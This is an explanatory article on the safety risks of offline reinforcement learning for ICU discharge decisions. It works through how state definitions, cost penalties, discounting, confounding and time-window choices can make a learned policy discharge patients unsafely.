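# Safety risks of offline reinforcement learning for clinical decisions such as hospital discharge

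## What a discharge policy learned from hospital records is

Offline reinforcement learning methods compute a decision rule from a fixed set of past records. In medicine, these records contain former patients' measurements, their clinicians' decisions and their outcomes. The rule, called a policy, gives an action for every condition a patient may be in. Researchers have computed policies for ventilator settings, for drug doses in sepsis (such as the AI Clinician of Komorowski and colleagues, from 2018) and for when to discharge patients from intensive care. They compute the policy without trying it on patients, which makes the method attractive but also creates most of its risks. The computation can give a high value to a decision that clinicians rarely took, or that they took only for patients who differed from the rest in ways the records omit.

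Discharge from intensive care is a simple case to study because the clinician has only two options, and it is usually clear within days or weeks whether the patient came back.

### The discharge decision

An intensive care unit (ICU) offers close monitoring, organ support such as mechanical ventilation, and more nurses per patient than an ordinary ward. A patient who leaves too early may deteriorate and return to the ICU, or die on the ward. A patient who stays too long risks a hospital infection, loses strength in bed, and occupies a bed that someone else may need. ICU beds are scarce. Japan had 5.8 per 100,000 people in 2022 (Ohbe, Sasabuchi and colleagues, 2025, *Predictors of and hospital-level variation in intensive care unit readmissions in Japan*), and Nepal has an estimated 2.8 (cited in Aryal, Paneru and colleagues, 2025, *Incidence, risk and impact of ICU readmission on patient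 outcomes*). Even so, clinicians are often slow to recognise that a patient is ready to leave (Wu, Shirley and colleagues, *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*).

Amagai, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined 185,241 adult ICU admissions in *The epidemiology of ICU readmissions across ten health systems* and found that 8.6% of ICU discharges were followed by a return to intensive care during the same hospital stay. Unplanned returns followed 1.9% of discharges within 24 hours and 4.5% within 72 hours. Of the readmitted patients, 20.6% died in hospital, compared with 2.1% of the others. In Japanese data covering 552,545 patients in 401 hospitals, only 4.0% returned, but 21.4% of those died in hospital. Aryal and colleagues found that 5.7% of patients returned in four units in Kathmandu, and 28% of these died during their second stay in intensive care. The worst recent figures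 come from *ICU Readmission and In-Hospital Mortality Rates for Patients Discharged from the ICU* (2025), a study of 1,190 patients who had survived a first ICU stay. In that study, 10.6% returned, and nearly half of those died in hospital.

Patients who come back tend to be sicker when they leave, and some would have died whenever they were discharged, so these gaps in mortality can't be attributed to early discharge alone. In Japan, patients who returned within two days had a median score of 4 at discharge on the SOFA scale, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24, while those who never returned had a median of 2.

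Readmission rates also omit some deaths. Ohbe and colleagues excluded from their rate 20,530 patients who left intensive care alive but died in the same hospital without returning to the ICU, more than four times the 4,735 who died after a readmission. Nearly half of the 20,530 were still on life-sustaining treatment the day they left the ICU, so many of these deaths probably reflect persistent severe illness rather than deterioration that ward staff missed. Still, under a policy that treated only readmissions as failures, all 20,530 discharges would count as successes. A more useful measure is unsuccessful discharge, meaning that the patient either returns to intensive care or dies within a set period, such as 30 days.

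### Keep or discharge as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model for repeated decisions is the Markov decision process. Lejarza, Calvert and colleagues (2021) model discharge this way in *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care*, using 12-hour steps. At each step the patient is in one state, a summary of their condition based on data such as vital signs and laboratory results, and there are two possible actions, keep and discharge. A transition probability is the chance that a patient in one state, given one action, is in another state at the next step. The simplest way to estimate it is to count all the occasions when a patient in state A stayed in the unit and find the fraction in which the patient was in state B 12 hours later. Discharge leads to one of two final states, successful or unsuccessful.

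The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A patient who has improved steadily for a week and a patient who nearly died last night are treated as identical if their summaries match this morning. The summary therefore has to include anything in a patient's history that matters for the decision.

A policy is a rule that assigns either "keep" or "discharge" to every state. The clinicians' policy is unwritten and consists of the decisions they actually made. The technical literature calls it the behaviour policy.

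To compare the two actions one needs a number for each. The Q-value of an action is the predicted long-run result of taking it in a given state and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, give in a form equivalent to this:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

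The value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the best action in each possible next state $s'$, weighted by the transition probability $P$. Costs are negative rewards. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later results and keeps an endless sum finite, but it has no practical meaning in the discharge problem.

In an example with invented numbers, the reward is −1 for each half-day in intensive care, −50 for an unsuccessful discharge and 0 for a successful one, with no discounting. A recovered patient has a 4% chance of an unsuccessful discharge, so the expected reward for discharge is −2. Another half-day would subtract a point without improving the patient's chances, so the policy discharges the patient. A borderline patient has a 10% chance of an unsuccessful discharge, so the expected reward for discharge is −5. Keeping this patient for another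 half-day subtracts 1 point and gives a 50% chance of recovery by the next step; otherwise the patient is still borderline and the policy faces the same choice again. If $q$ is the value of keeping the borderline patient, then $q = -1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}q$, so $q = -4$. This is higher than −5, so the policy keeps the patient.

The decision depends on the penalties assigned to each outcome, and no amount of data can determine which penalties are right. If an unsuccessful discharge carried a penalty of 30 points instead of 50, the expected score would be −3 for discharging the borderline patient and −3.1 for keeping them, so the same patient would go to the ward. The −3.1 consists of a 1-point penalty for another half day, plus the average of −1.2 and −3, because the patient would then be equally likely to be discharged as recovered or as borderline.

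With hundreds of states, a computer can solve the equation by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. It then picks the action with the higher Q-value in each state. The −4 for keeping a borderline patient depends on the −2 for discharging a recovered one, so an error in one state's estimate also affects the estimates for the states that lead to it.

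### Earlier discharge models

Operations researchers were computing similar discharge rules well before 2021, and Lejarza and colleagues review their work. Kreke and colleagues (2008) modelled when to discharge patients with pneumonia-related sepsis to maximise expected survival. They used the SOFA score as the patient's state and found that in some cases the level of illness at which discharge is best changes during the stay. Chan and colleagues (2012) considered a full unit with a new patient arriving, and proposed discharging the patient with the lowest "criticality index". In their numerical experiments, this cut the load from readmissions by nearly 30% relative to selected other rules. Shi and colleagues (2021) combined a personalised readmission forecast with the current number of occupied beds to choose whom to discharge each day. In their results, readmission risk fell from 32% to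 28%, while the average stay rose by about five hours, from 3.33 to 3.55 days. The two older models used coarse states, either a single severity score or a label from a short list of conditions. Later work tries to derive the states from the full electronic record, which describes patients better but spreads the same number of patients over many more states.

### A risk score is not a policy

Most machine learning research on hospital discharge predicts readmission but doesn't recommend whether to discharge the patient. *Deep learning models for ICU readmission prediction* (Koumantakis, Colombi et al., 2025) reviewed the deep-learning models and judged the quality of the evidence poor. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib et al., 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, distinguishes the question "what will happen" from the question "what should be done". Even an excellent prediction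 of readmission can leave open whether to discharge the patient.

The borderline patient has a 10% risk of an unsuccessful discharge. Suppose another patient has the same risk but a chronic condition, so that another half-day in the unit changes nothing. A risk score gives both patients the same number, but the borderline patient should stay and the chronic patient should leave now. Keeping the borderline patient is worth −4 and discharge is worth −5. For the chronic patient, discharge is also worth −5, but keeping them loses a point and leads back to the same choice, so it is worth −6 at best. The right decision depends on how much good the next twelve hours would do, which a readmission score doesn't estimate. Hospitals that use a score have to choose a threshold to turn it into a decision, and the people involved want different thresholds. A clinician may want a list of everyone who might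 be ready, while a bed manager wants only those who will almost certainly leave.

A further difference, more important for safety, is that a risk score describes what happened under the clinicians' choices, while a policy changes those choices. A score that is accurate for every past patient can therefore still mislead when someone uses it as a rule for discharge. Suppose 5% of discharges from some patient state were unsuccessful. That is the rate among patients whom clinicians chose to discharge. A policy that recommends discharge for everybody in that state also covers the patients whom clinicians held back, and nobody has observed the rate for them.

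### Learning from a fixed record

In its original form, reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The program acts, observes the result, revises its policy and acts again, so each new policy produces new data. If the program overrates an action, it will soon take that action, get a bad result, and lower its estimate of the action's value. In intensive care, this would mean moving patients who might not be ready to the ward to see which ones have to return. In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine and colleagues define it, another policy collected the data once, the data do not change during training, and the new policy is used only after training ends. The program therefore cannot correct an overrated action by trying it during training. Levine and colleagues add that many standard algorithms can in principle learn from another policy's data, but often fail when they cannot collect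 new data of their own.

Much of this research relies on MIMIC, a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than forty thousand critical care patients from 2001 to 2012, and *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) covers 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people from 2008 to 2022. A second ICU stay in MIMIC-IV may be an unplanned readmission or a return from a planned procedure. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues found no perfect way to separate the two, so anyone who learns a discharge policy from the data must decide which returns count as failures.

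Even tens of thousands of stays may contain few examples of some decisions. A five-day stay includes a keep decision every twelve hours but at most one discharge. Those discharges are spread over hundreds of states and cluster in the healthy ones, because clinicians seldom discharge patients who look ill. Some pairs of state and action therefore have only a handful of examples, a problem known as sparse transitions. Suppose the records contain 20 discharges from the borderline state, where the true failure rate is 10%. On average two would fail, but about four times in ten chance alone will produce one failure or none. With one failure, the estimated rate is 5%, the estimated value of discharge rises from −5 to −2.5, and the policy sends every borderline patient to the ward. Such errors do not cancel out over many states, because the policy takes whichever action has the higher estimate and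 so tends to choose discharge where chance made it look safe.

The other weakness is that clinicians chose whom to discharge rather than assigning patients at random, and some of their reasons are not in the data. In Kathmandu 932 of the 2,955 patients left intensive care at night, and Aryal and colleagues explain that night discharges often make room for incoming emergencies. If the records lack the number of free beds, a patient whom staff moved out to make room looks the same as one they judged ready. The ward may also have fewer and less senior staff at night, which other studies have linked to readmission. In that case the hour influences both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome, which statisticians call confounding. A failure rate computed from those discharges mixes the effect of leaving intensive care with the effect of arriving on a thinly staffed ward. The distortion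 may be small or undetectable. In these four units 29% of the readmitted patients had left at night, against 32% of the others, a difference well within chance. But where the distortion exists, adding records from hospitals with the same discharge practices would not remove it and would only narrow the margin of error around the distorted rate.

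## Defining the decision: states, time steps, costs and bad outcomes

The builders of a discharge policy must choose how to describe a patient, how often to make a decision, what cost to assign each outcome, and how long to watch for a bad one. The algorithm solves only the problem these choices define, and some choices that look like minor details determine which patients are discharged. Lejarza and colleagues set out all of these choices in a 2021 preprint (a journal version followed in 2023), so their model is the example used from here on.

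### Four hundred states

The records come from MIMIC-III and cover 51,675 ICU stays, based on adding up the preprint's table of patient characteristics. The preprint's text instead gives more than 400,000 patients, roughly ten times the number in the database.

Lejarza and colleagues cut each stay into 12-hour windows and described each window with 32 variables. Twenty are vital signs and laboratory results, and eight are treatments: antibiotics, fluids and six drugs that support the heart or blood pressure. The other four are age, weight, time already spent in the unit, and whether any organ is failing. They averaged most measurements over the window and added up the amounts of urine, drugs and fluids. They replaced missing measurements with the last recorded value and assumed that a patient had not received a drug if it had no entry.

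They then sorted the windows into groups with k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every window to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its windows, and repeats until the groups settle. It searches for the groups $Y_i$ and centres $c_i$ that minimise the total squared distance:

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{y \in Y_i} \lVert y - c_i \rVert^2$$

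Each group is a state, and a new patient belongs to the state with the nearest centre. Lejarza and colleagues chose 400 states as a compromise, because fewer would put patients in quite different conditions in the same state, and more would leave too few patients in each to estimate what happens next. Patients survived 36,230 of the stays, an average of about 90 discharges per state before the researchers set any aside for testing, though the discharges are spread unevenly across states.

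The meaning of "nearest" depends on how each variable is scaled. Lejarza and colleagues rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1. Organ dysfunction is a yes-or-no variable, so two patients who differ on it are 1 apart on that variable. If the recorded heart rates run from 30 to 180, a rise from 80 to 110 beats per minute is a distance of 0.2. Because the algorithm squares distances, that rise counts only 1/25 as much as a difference in organ dysfunction, a weighting no clinician chose. Averaging can also hide short periods of abnormal readings. A patient whose mean blood pressure was 80 for eleven hours and 50 for one hour has an average of 77.5, which looks healthy.

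The Markov assumption, that earlier states don't matter once the present one is known, needs checking against real patients. Lejarza and colleagues ran 500 simulations from each state and found that the time patients stayed there followed the exponential curve that a memoryless process should produce. But the simulations used the estimated transition probabilities, which are memoryless by construction, so the curve would have appeared whatever real patients did. A more useful test would group real patients in the same state by their previous state and check whether the groups differ in where they go next.

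Lejarza and colleagues report that their policy may recommend discharging patients who improve briefly, then deteriorate and die in hospital. They attribute this to the Markov property, and suggest either a short "wait-and-see" period before acting on a recommendation or adding earlier measurements to the state.

Other researchers use a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary of the stay as each new window arrives. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use one to turn the history of 38 variables into 128 numbers, which serve as the state. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning Policies for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained a similar network to predict both the next measurements and death. Such a network can retain a patient's history, but it doesn't produce a list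 of states, so a clinician can't count how many patients in each state left and how many came back.

### Keeping a patient cannot kill

If the policy does not discharge a patient, the patient is in one of the 400 states again 12 hours later. Discharge leads to one of two absorbing states, successful or unsuccessful, which the patient never leaves.

Patients who are kept in the hospital are also treated, but the model contains no treatment decisions. The transition probabilities after "keep" reflect how the Boston clinicians treated patients in that state between 2001 and 2012. A hospital that treats such patients differently would need different probabilities, and so might the same hospital today.

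The list has no state for death in hospital, even though 15,445 of the 51,675 stays (30%) ended that way. Lejarza and colleagues count these deaths as unsuccessful discharges from the patient's last state. This makes discharge from the sickest states look more dangerous but doesn't change how dangerous it looks to keep a patient. The model can represent some harm from staying, such as an infection, because a patient who stays may move to a sicker state. But a patient who stays cannot die in the model, and another half-day has the same cost in the worst state as it does for a patient who is nearly well.

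Suppose 20% of the patients in some state die in the unit within 12 hours. In the model, all of them reach the next step, and some go on to recover. The estimated value of keeping them in the unit is therefore too high, and the error carries over to the estimated value of every state that leads to this one.

One could add a third absorbing state, death in intensive care, with its own penalty. Its probability would be the number of deaths from a state divided by the number of times patients in that state stayed in intensive care. But clinicians seldom discharge patients from the sickest states, so the estimated risk of discharge there may be badly wrong. If the estimate is too low, the policy can avoid the new penalty by sending dying patients to the ward.

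### What a failed discharge costs

Lejarza and colleagues minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. Keeping a patient costs 1 per time step. The discharge action and a successful outcome both cost 0. An unsuccessful discharge costs $g(UD)$, which they vary. The discount factor is 0.95.

With $g(UD) = 2$, a failed discharge might seem to be as bad as two more half-days in intensive care. It is far worse than that. A patient who enters the unsuccessful state never leaves it, and the model charges 2 again at every later step, each charge counting 5% less than the one before:

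$$J(UD) = 2 + 0.95 \cdot 2 + 0.95^2 \cdot 2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1 - 0.95} = 40$$

The patient reaches that state one step after discharge, so discharging someone whose risk of failure is $p$ costs $0.95 \times 40 \times p = 38p$. If failure is certain, the cost equals that of 38 half-days, or 19 days, of intensive care. Lejarza and colleagues propose that hospital managers and clinicians set $g(UD)$ to suit their preferences, but anyone who overlooked the repeated charge would underestimate the penalty by a factor of 19. Small changes to $g(UD)$ also matter. In their tests, raising it from about 2 to about 3 changed the predicted average stay from 0.88 days shorter than the clinicians' to 2.4 days longer.

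For the borderline patient with a 10% risk, discharging now has a cost of 3.8. Keeping the patient for one step and then discharging them at a new risk $p'$ has a cost of $1 + 0.95 \times 38p'$, or $1 + 36.1p'$. This is below 3.8 only if $p'$ is below about 7.8%, so the policy keeps the patient for another half-day only if that would cut the risk by more than a fifth.

If a patient cannot improve, keeping them forever costs $1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = 20$. At a 45% risk of death or readmission, discharge costs 17.1, so the policy sends the patient to the ward at once. At a 60% risk, discharge costs 22.8, so the policy keeps the patient indefinitely. The two costs are equal at a risk of $20/38$, about 53%. With $g(UD) = 3$, discharge costs $57p$ and this threshold falls to about 35%.

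The patient at 60% gains nothing from staying, but the policy keeps them because discounting reduces the cost of a later failure. Delaying an expected cost of 22.8 by one step reduces it by 5%, or 1.14, while the extra half-day adds only 1. Without discounting, and with a fixed one-off penalty, delay would not reduce the expected cost, and the policy would immediately discharge every patient who cannot improve, however high the risk.

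Lejarza and colleagues use discounting because it makes the equations easier to solve, and write that it has no practical significance here. It does affect the decisions, though, as one can see by changing the discount in their cost function:

| Discount per step | $g(UD)$ | Weight of one failure, in half-days | Keep a 10% patient for one more step if the risk would fall below | Discharge a patient who cannot improve if the risk is below |
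|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 38 | 7.8% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 57 | 8.7% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 198 | 9.6% | 51% |

Raising the discount from 0.95 to 0.99 makes a failure weigh five times as much, although $g(UD)$ is still 2. The borderline patient is now kept for a much smaller improvement. The last column barely changes, because the repeated costs of failure and of keeping a patient grow together. If a failure instead had a one-time cost of 40, then at a discount of 0.99 the total cost would be 100 for keeping a patient forever and at most 39.6 for discharge, so every patient who cannot improve would be discharged. The 53% threshold therefore depends on both the discount and the repeated cost of failure, and no clinician chose it as an acceptable risk.

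A safer way to set the penalty is to start by asking how many extra days in intensive care would be worth spending to prevent one failed discharge. The builders can convert the answer into $g(UD)$, then show clinicians the risks at which the policy discharges patients.

The penalty for keeping a patient also doesn't depend on how full the ward is. It is 1 whether half the beds are empty or another patient is waiting for the last one. Chan and colleagues and Shi and colleagues included occupancy in their models. This lets a policy respond to a full unit, but it also means that one patient may leave earlier because another has arrived. The hospital has to decide whether that is acceptable.

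### Which failures count, and for how long

The model gives readmission and death within 30 days the same penalty. How much this matters depends on how common each outcome is at a given hospital. The table for MIMIC-III lists 5,860 stays with a readmission within 30 days and only 870 with a death outside hospital in that time, so the penalty mostly represents readmission. *ICU Readmission and In-Hospital Mortality Rates for Patients Discharged from the ICU* reports that, of 1,190 patients who survived a first ICU stay, 126 returned to the unit and 192 died on the ward. Since nearly everyone considers death worse than readmission, a penalty that suits the MIMIC-III mix would be too low for this one. Separate penalties would solve this, but they would require the model's designers to specify how much worse death is.

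Thirty days is a convention, and Lejarza and colleagues mention 60 and 90 as other common choices. A longer period catches more failures, but also more that a different discharge time could not have prevented.

The best recent data on timing cover returns to hospital, not to intensive care. In *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, Alkayali, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied 617,841 discharges from 19 Mayo Clinic hospitals. Patients returned within 30 days after 16.3% of discharges. Of these returns, 68.2% came in the first 14 days and 15.4% between days 22 and 30.

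Alkayali and colleagues also examined whether information available at discharge could identify who would return in each period. Of the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk for the first week, 58.3% returned that week. For days 22 to 30, the figure was 12.9%. Part of this drop occurred because returns became rarer, falling from 7.6% of all patients in the first week to 3.0% of those still at risk in the last period. But the high-risk group also returned almost eight times as often as average in the first week and only about four times as often in the last period. The pattern was less clear in MIMIC-IV, where the models ranked patients about as well for the last period as for the first. In both sets of records, vital signs predicted return less well than earlier illness, earlier hospital use and where a patient went after discharge, none of which changes with another half-day in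 intensive care.

A risk that is the same whether the patient leaves now or tomorrow should not affect the choice, but in a discounted model it does. Adding 20 percentage points of unavoidable risk to both options raises the cost of discharge by 7.6 but the cost of waiting one step by only 7.22. The difference of 0.38 favours keeping the patient and offsets more than a third of the cost of a half-day. A long follow-up period therefore biases the policy towards keeping patients with chronic illness in hospital, in addition to the noise that unrelated failures add to every estimate.

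The timing of returns to intensive care varies a good deal. In the Japanese data, Ohbe and colleagues found that 21.4% of readmissions came within two days, 32.8% after 14 days or more, and 12.2% after 30 days or more. In Kathmandu, Aryal and colleagues found that 40% came within 48 hours, with a median of three days. A 48-hour limit would include about twice the share of readmissions in Kathmandu as in Japan, and a 30-day limit would miss about an eighth of the Japanese ones. Because no single period is right for both, a builder can compute the policy with limits of 7, 14 and 30 days and ask clinicians to review the patients whose recommendation changes.

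A sedation study provides some evidence of what happens when the objective omits death. Romero-Hernández and Camara used 47,144 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV to compute two policies for hourly doses of opioids and sedatives. One minimised reported pain, and the other minimised both pain and death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight on death. Both mostly resembled what clinicians did. They then measured how closely the doses in each held-out stay agreed with each policy. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain, but mortality was higher in stays that agreed more closely with the pain-only policy and lower in those that agreed more closely with the other.

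Romero-Hernández and Camara call these effects modest and describe them as associations, not proof of cause. Severity could explain much of the result. The pain-only policy tended to favour the opioid-heavy dosing that clinicians gave to patients with more chronic illnesses, who die more often anyway. The second policy learned to prefer doses associated with survival in the training records, so we would expect the same association in similar records even if its doses saved nobody. The comparison does show that two policies can look equally good on the short-term measure but differ on mortality. For the same reason, anyone who trained a policy to reduce length of stay alone, or readmissions alone, would need to check deaths separately.

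### When the decision happened

Each state in the model summarises a 12-hour window, and the action comes at the end of that window. For a discharge, the window ends when the patient leaves the unit, but clinicians may have made the decision hours earlier. In the meantime, nurses remove lines, stop infusions that the ward cannot manage and prepare the patient for transfer. Eight of the 32 variables are treatments, so the last window can describe a patient whom staff have already prepared to leave.

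The general problem is look-ahead bias. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) explain in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that measurements taken after an action begins partly reflect the action itself. In the discharge problem, this would teach the policy that patients without infusions leave safely, which doesn't help when clinicians have not yet decided whether to stop the infusion or discharge the patient. If a patient were ready to leave but still on an infusion, the records would show few discharges from that patient's state. And a patient whose treatment clinicians have withdrawn because it is futile would look, on those eight variables, like one who no longer needs it.

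If a patient leaves three hours into a twelve-hour window, the recorded urine and drug totals cover only those three hours. Unless the builders convert totals to hourly rates, a low total can be another clue that the patient left.

Lejarza and colleagues did not test for look-ahead bias. They found that a separate model could predict the clinicians' discharges from data in the same window, scoring 0.920 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Look-ahead bias would produce a high score, but so would clinicians sensibly discharging patients who look well.

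The usual remedy is to take the state from the window before the action, as Sun and Tang do, following earlier work by Tang and colleagues (2025). This keeps later information out of the state, but it can also leave out the event that prompted the decision.

Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin. Among 12,238 ICU patients in MIMIC-IV who were receiving continuous insulin, they found 39,342 pairs in which a high glucose reading preceded a dose increase, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a low reading preceded a dose cut, with a median delay of 8 minutes. They then divided the records into windows of one to four hours and took each state from the preceding window. In more than 70% of the pairs, the reading and the dose change fell in the same window. A dose increase then appeared to follow from an older reading and to cause the high glucose that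 had actually prompted it.

Even one-hour windows often fail to separate a reading from the response to it. If the response comes 14 minutes after the reading, and the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window, both land in the same window 77% of the time (46 minutes out of 60). With a 12-hour window, the figure is 98%.

This reversal would bias a discharge policy towards moving patients who are no longer well. Suppose several patients look well overnight and staff plan to move them to the ward in the afternoon. One develops a fever at ten in the morning, so the clinicians cancel that transfer. The others go to the ward and do fine, while the patient with the fever stays in the unit and gets worse. If the state uses only data from the night before, all of these patients look equally well, and keeping a patient in the unit appears more harmful than discharge because the state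 leaves out the fever that the clinicians acted on. A policy computed from such records would favour discharge for everyone who looked well overnight, including a patient who has since developed a fever, until the next time window records the fever.

Recording the time of the decision would reduce both problems. The state could then include everything up to the decision and nothing after it. If the records contain only the time of departure, the builders can end the state window a few hours earlier and see how many recommendations change.

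### A simulated trial of fixed time steps

Nearly all studies in this field use fixed time windows. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 converted the records to regular intervals. Of the other seven, three already had regular data, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one modelled the actual intervals.

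To see how much harm this does, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They changed it so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours. A program trained by trial and error in the simulator stood in for the clinician, and the researchers chose a competent but imperfect version to leave room for improvement. They recorded 10 million steps of its decisions and prepared the data in four ways: with the original timing, as if there had been a new decision every 10 minutes, and averaged over windows of 2 or 4 hours. They trained three algorithms on each of the four datasets, then tested the resulting policies on simulated patients not used in training.

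The two algorithms that try to improve on past decisions did best with the original timing, where they clearly beat the simulated clinician. With 4-hour windows, every policy did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the unprocessed data. The only policy trained on altered timing that beat the clinician used 10-minute decisions, and its advantage was slight. The researchers also estimated each policy's performance from the records alone, as they would have to in a real hospital. These estimates rated the policies trained on averaged data 1.5 to 3 times better than the clinician, but those policies actually only matched it or did worse. The estimates could not reveal the error because they came from the same distorted records as the policies.

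The effect is probably not the same size for discharge. Glucose can change within minutes, but readiness for discharge usually develops over hours or days. The simulated clinician also acted at random times, while real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. All three algorithms in the trial learn a policy without estimating transition probabilities, which Lejarza and colleagues estimate first. But the discharge model uses windows three times as long as those that performed worst in the trial, and nobody has run an equivalent test for it.

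Frost and colleagues recommend a semi-Markov decision process, which keeps the actual time between decisions. If the next decision comes after a time $\Delta t$, the Q-value becomes

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma^{\Delta t} \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

where $r$ now includes all the rewards over that interval, with the later ones discounted. For discharge, the decisions could fall at the actual ward rounds. If those were at eight in the morning and six in the evening, keeping a patient would cost ten hours of care after the first round and fourteen after the second. The time of day could also enter the state. None of the 32 variables of Lejarza and colleagues records it, so their policy cannot distinguish a discharge at three in the afternoon from one at three in the morning, when the ward may have fewer staff.

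### Shorter steps

Shorter time steps may distort the records less than long ones. Sun and Tang tested them for sepsis, where most researchers have copied the 4-hour steps of the AI Clinician. Of the 13 earlier studies they list, ten used only 4-hour steps. Sun and Tang prepared data from 18,377 ICU stays in MIMIC-III in steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The policies chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, with the fluid limits adjusted to the length of the step. Sun and Tang also converted each policy's actions so that they could score it on data with any of the four step lengths, which let them compare all the policies on the same test.

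The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so one can read the scores as estimated survival percentages. The clinicians' score was 94.09. On the 1-hour test data, using the more stable of two training methods, the policies with 1-hour, 2-hour and 8-hour steps scored 95.82, 96.26 and 93.33. The 4-hour policy scored highest, at 97.58, but on much less usable data. On the 4-hour test data, all four policies scored between 94.37 and 94.92. Sun and Tang conclude that steps of 1 or 2 hours gave the best and most stable results overall. But the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the ranking changed with the second training method. The results are a reason to test different step lengths, but they don't establish which is best.

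Shorter steps also make a policy harder to evaluate. To estimate its performance from old records, Sun and Tang give more weight to stays in which the clinicians' decisions resemble the policy's. A five-day stay contains 10 discharge decisions at 12-hour intervals and 120 at hourly intervals, and each is another chance for the clinicians and the policy to differ. With short steps, a few stays therefore get most of the weight. The test set held about 2,750 stays. For policies scored at their own step length, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted stays that would provide as much information) was 306 with 8-hour steps and 48 with 1-hour steps.

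Long steps lose information about short stays. Sun and Tang had to drop every stay shorter than one 8-hour step, and warn that this may have biased their sample. In the discharge data, 23,303 of the 51,675 stays lasted two days or less, so 12-hour steps leave nearly half the stays with only a few decisions each.

Changing the step length also changes how much delayed outcomes are discounted. Sun and Tang report training with a single discount factor of 0.99 per step. Survival two days later therefore counts for 62% of its full value with 1-hour steps and 94% with 8-hour steps. Their comparison varies the discount per hour as well as the step length, although they removed discounting when they scored the policies.

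The same thing would happen to the discharge model. If its builders switched to 6-hour steps and kept the other numbers the same, a failure would still count as much as 38 steps of intensive care, but those steps would last nine and a half days instead of 19. To keep roughly the same preferences, they would need to raise the discount factor to about 0.975 and halve both the charge for keeping a patient and $g(UD)$.

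## Checking why sick patients can look safe to discharge in the records

Among the 400 states that Lejarza and colleagues mapped, those with the highest in-hospital death rates also had the lowest 30-day readmission rates. States of moderate severity had the highest readmission rates. If readmission were the only measure of safety, the sickest patients in the unit would look like the safest ones to send to the ward.

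Sick patients can look safe to discharge in the records because patients who die can't be readmitted, because clinicians act on information the records omit, or because intensive treatment hides the risk that made it necessary. More than one of these causes may affect the same state, and each needs its own check.

### Patients who die cannot return

Lejarza and colleagues attribute the pattern in their map to selection. Patients in the worst states either died in hospital, and so could not return, or were discharged only after improving. The map averages over all 12-hour windows in a state, so a stay that ends in a safe discharge also makes the critical state the patient was in a week earlier look safer.

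Suppose 100 patients pass through a severe state. Seventy die in the unit, and the other 30 recover over the next week and leave from a healthier state. Three of those 30 are readmitted, so the severe state has a readmission rate of 3%. Of 100 patients who pass through a moderate state, five die and 95 leave, 12 of whom are readmitted, for a rate of 12%. The severe state looks four times safer, but clinicians discharged nobody from it, and its 3% rate comes from patients who stayed until they had recovered.

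Counting only the patients who left directly from a state removes part of this error, but it still ignores everyone who died there. Lejarza and colleagues correct for this by counting those deaths as failed discharges, but did not apply the correction in their main comparison with the clinicians. The test set for that comparison contained only stays that ended in discharge, so it did not penalize a policy that would have sent dying patients to the ward.

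### What clinicians saw and the records omit

Confounding by indication occurs when the reason for a treatment also affects the outcome. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, give an example from sepsis. Severely ill patients may receive fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse, so early fluids can look harmful. By contrast, the bias usually makes discharge look safe and a longer stay look dangerous, because clinicians discharge the patients who seem well.

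Adjusting for the recorded state removes this bias only if the state contains everything that guided the decision, which it rarely does. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that clinicians rely on what they see and on conversations with patients, and that hospitals don't usually code either in the record. Emergency patients may also have no earlier record at the hospital, so a chronic illness can be missing from the data.

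Suppose 200 patients are in the same fairly severe state. Forty look well at the bedside because they are alert, eating and breathing comfortably. Clinicians discharge 36 of these, and 5% of such discharges fail. The other 160 look ill. Clinicians discharge only four, and 30% of such discharges fail. On average, three of the 40 recorded discharges fail, or 7.5%. If a policy discharged all 200 patients, 50 of the discharges would fail, or 25%. With a penalty of 50 points for a failed discharge, the value of discharge estimated from the records is −3.75, while the true value for the whole group is −12.5.

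A hospital's records can also miss failed discharges among patients who went to another hospital. Suppose ten patients leave a hospital's ICU, six for the ward and four for another hospital. One of the six returns to the ICU, and two of the four enter intensive care at the other hospital. The first hospital's records show one failed discharge in ten, although there were three.

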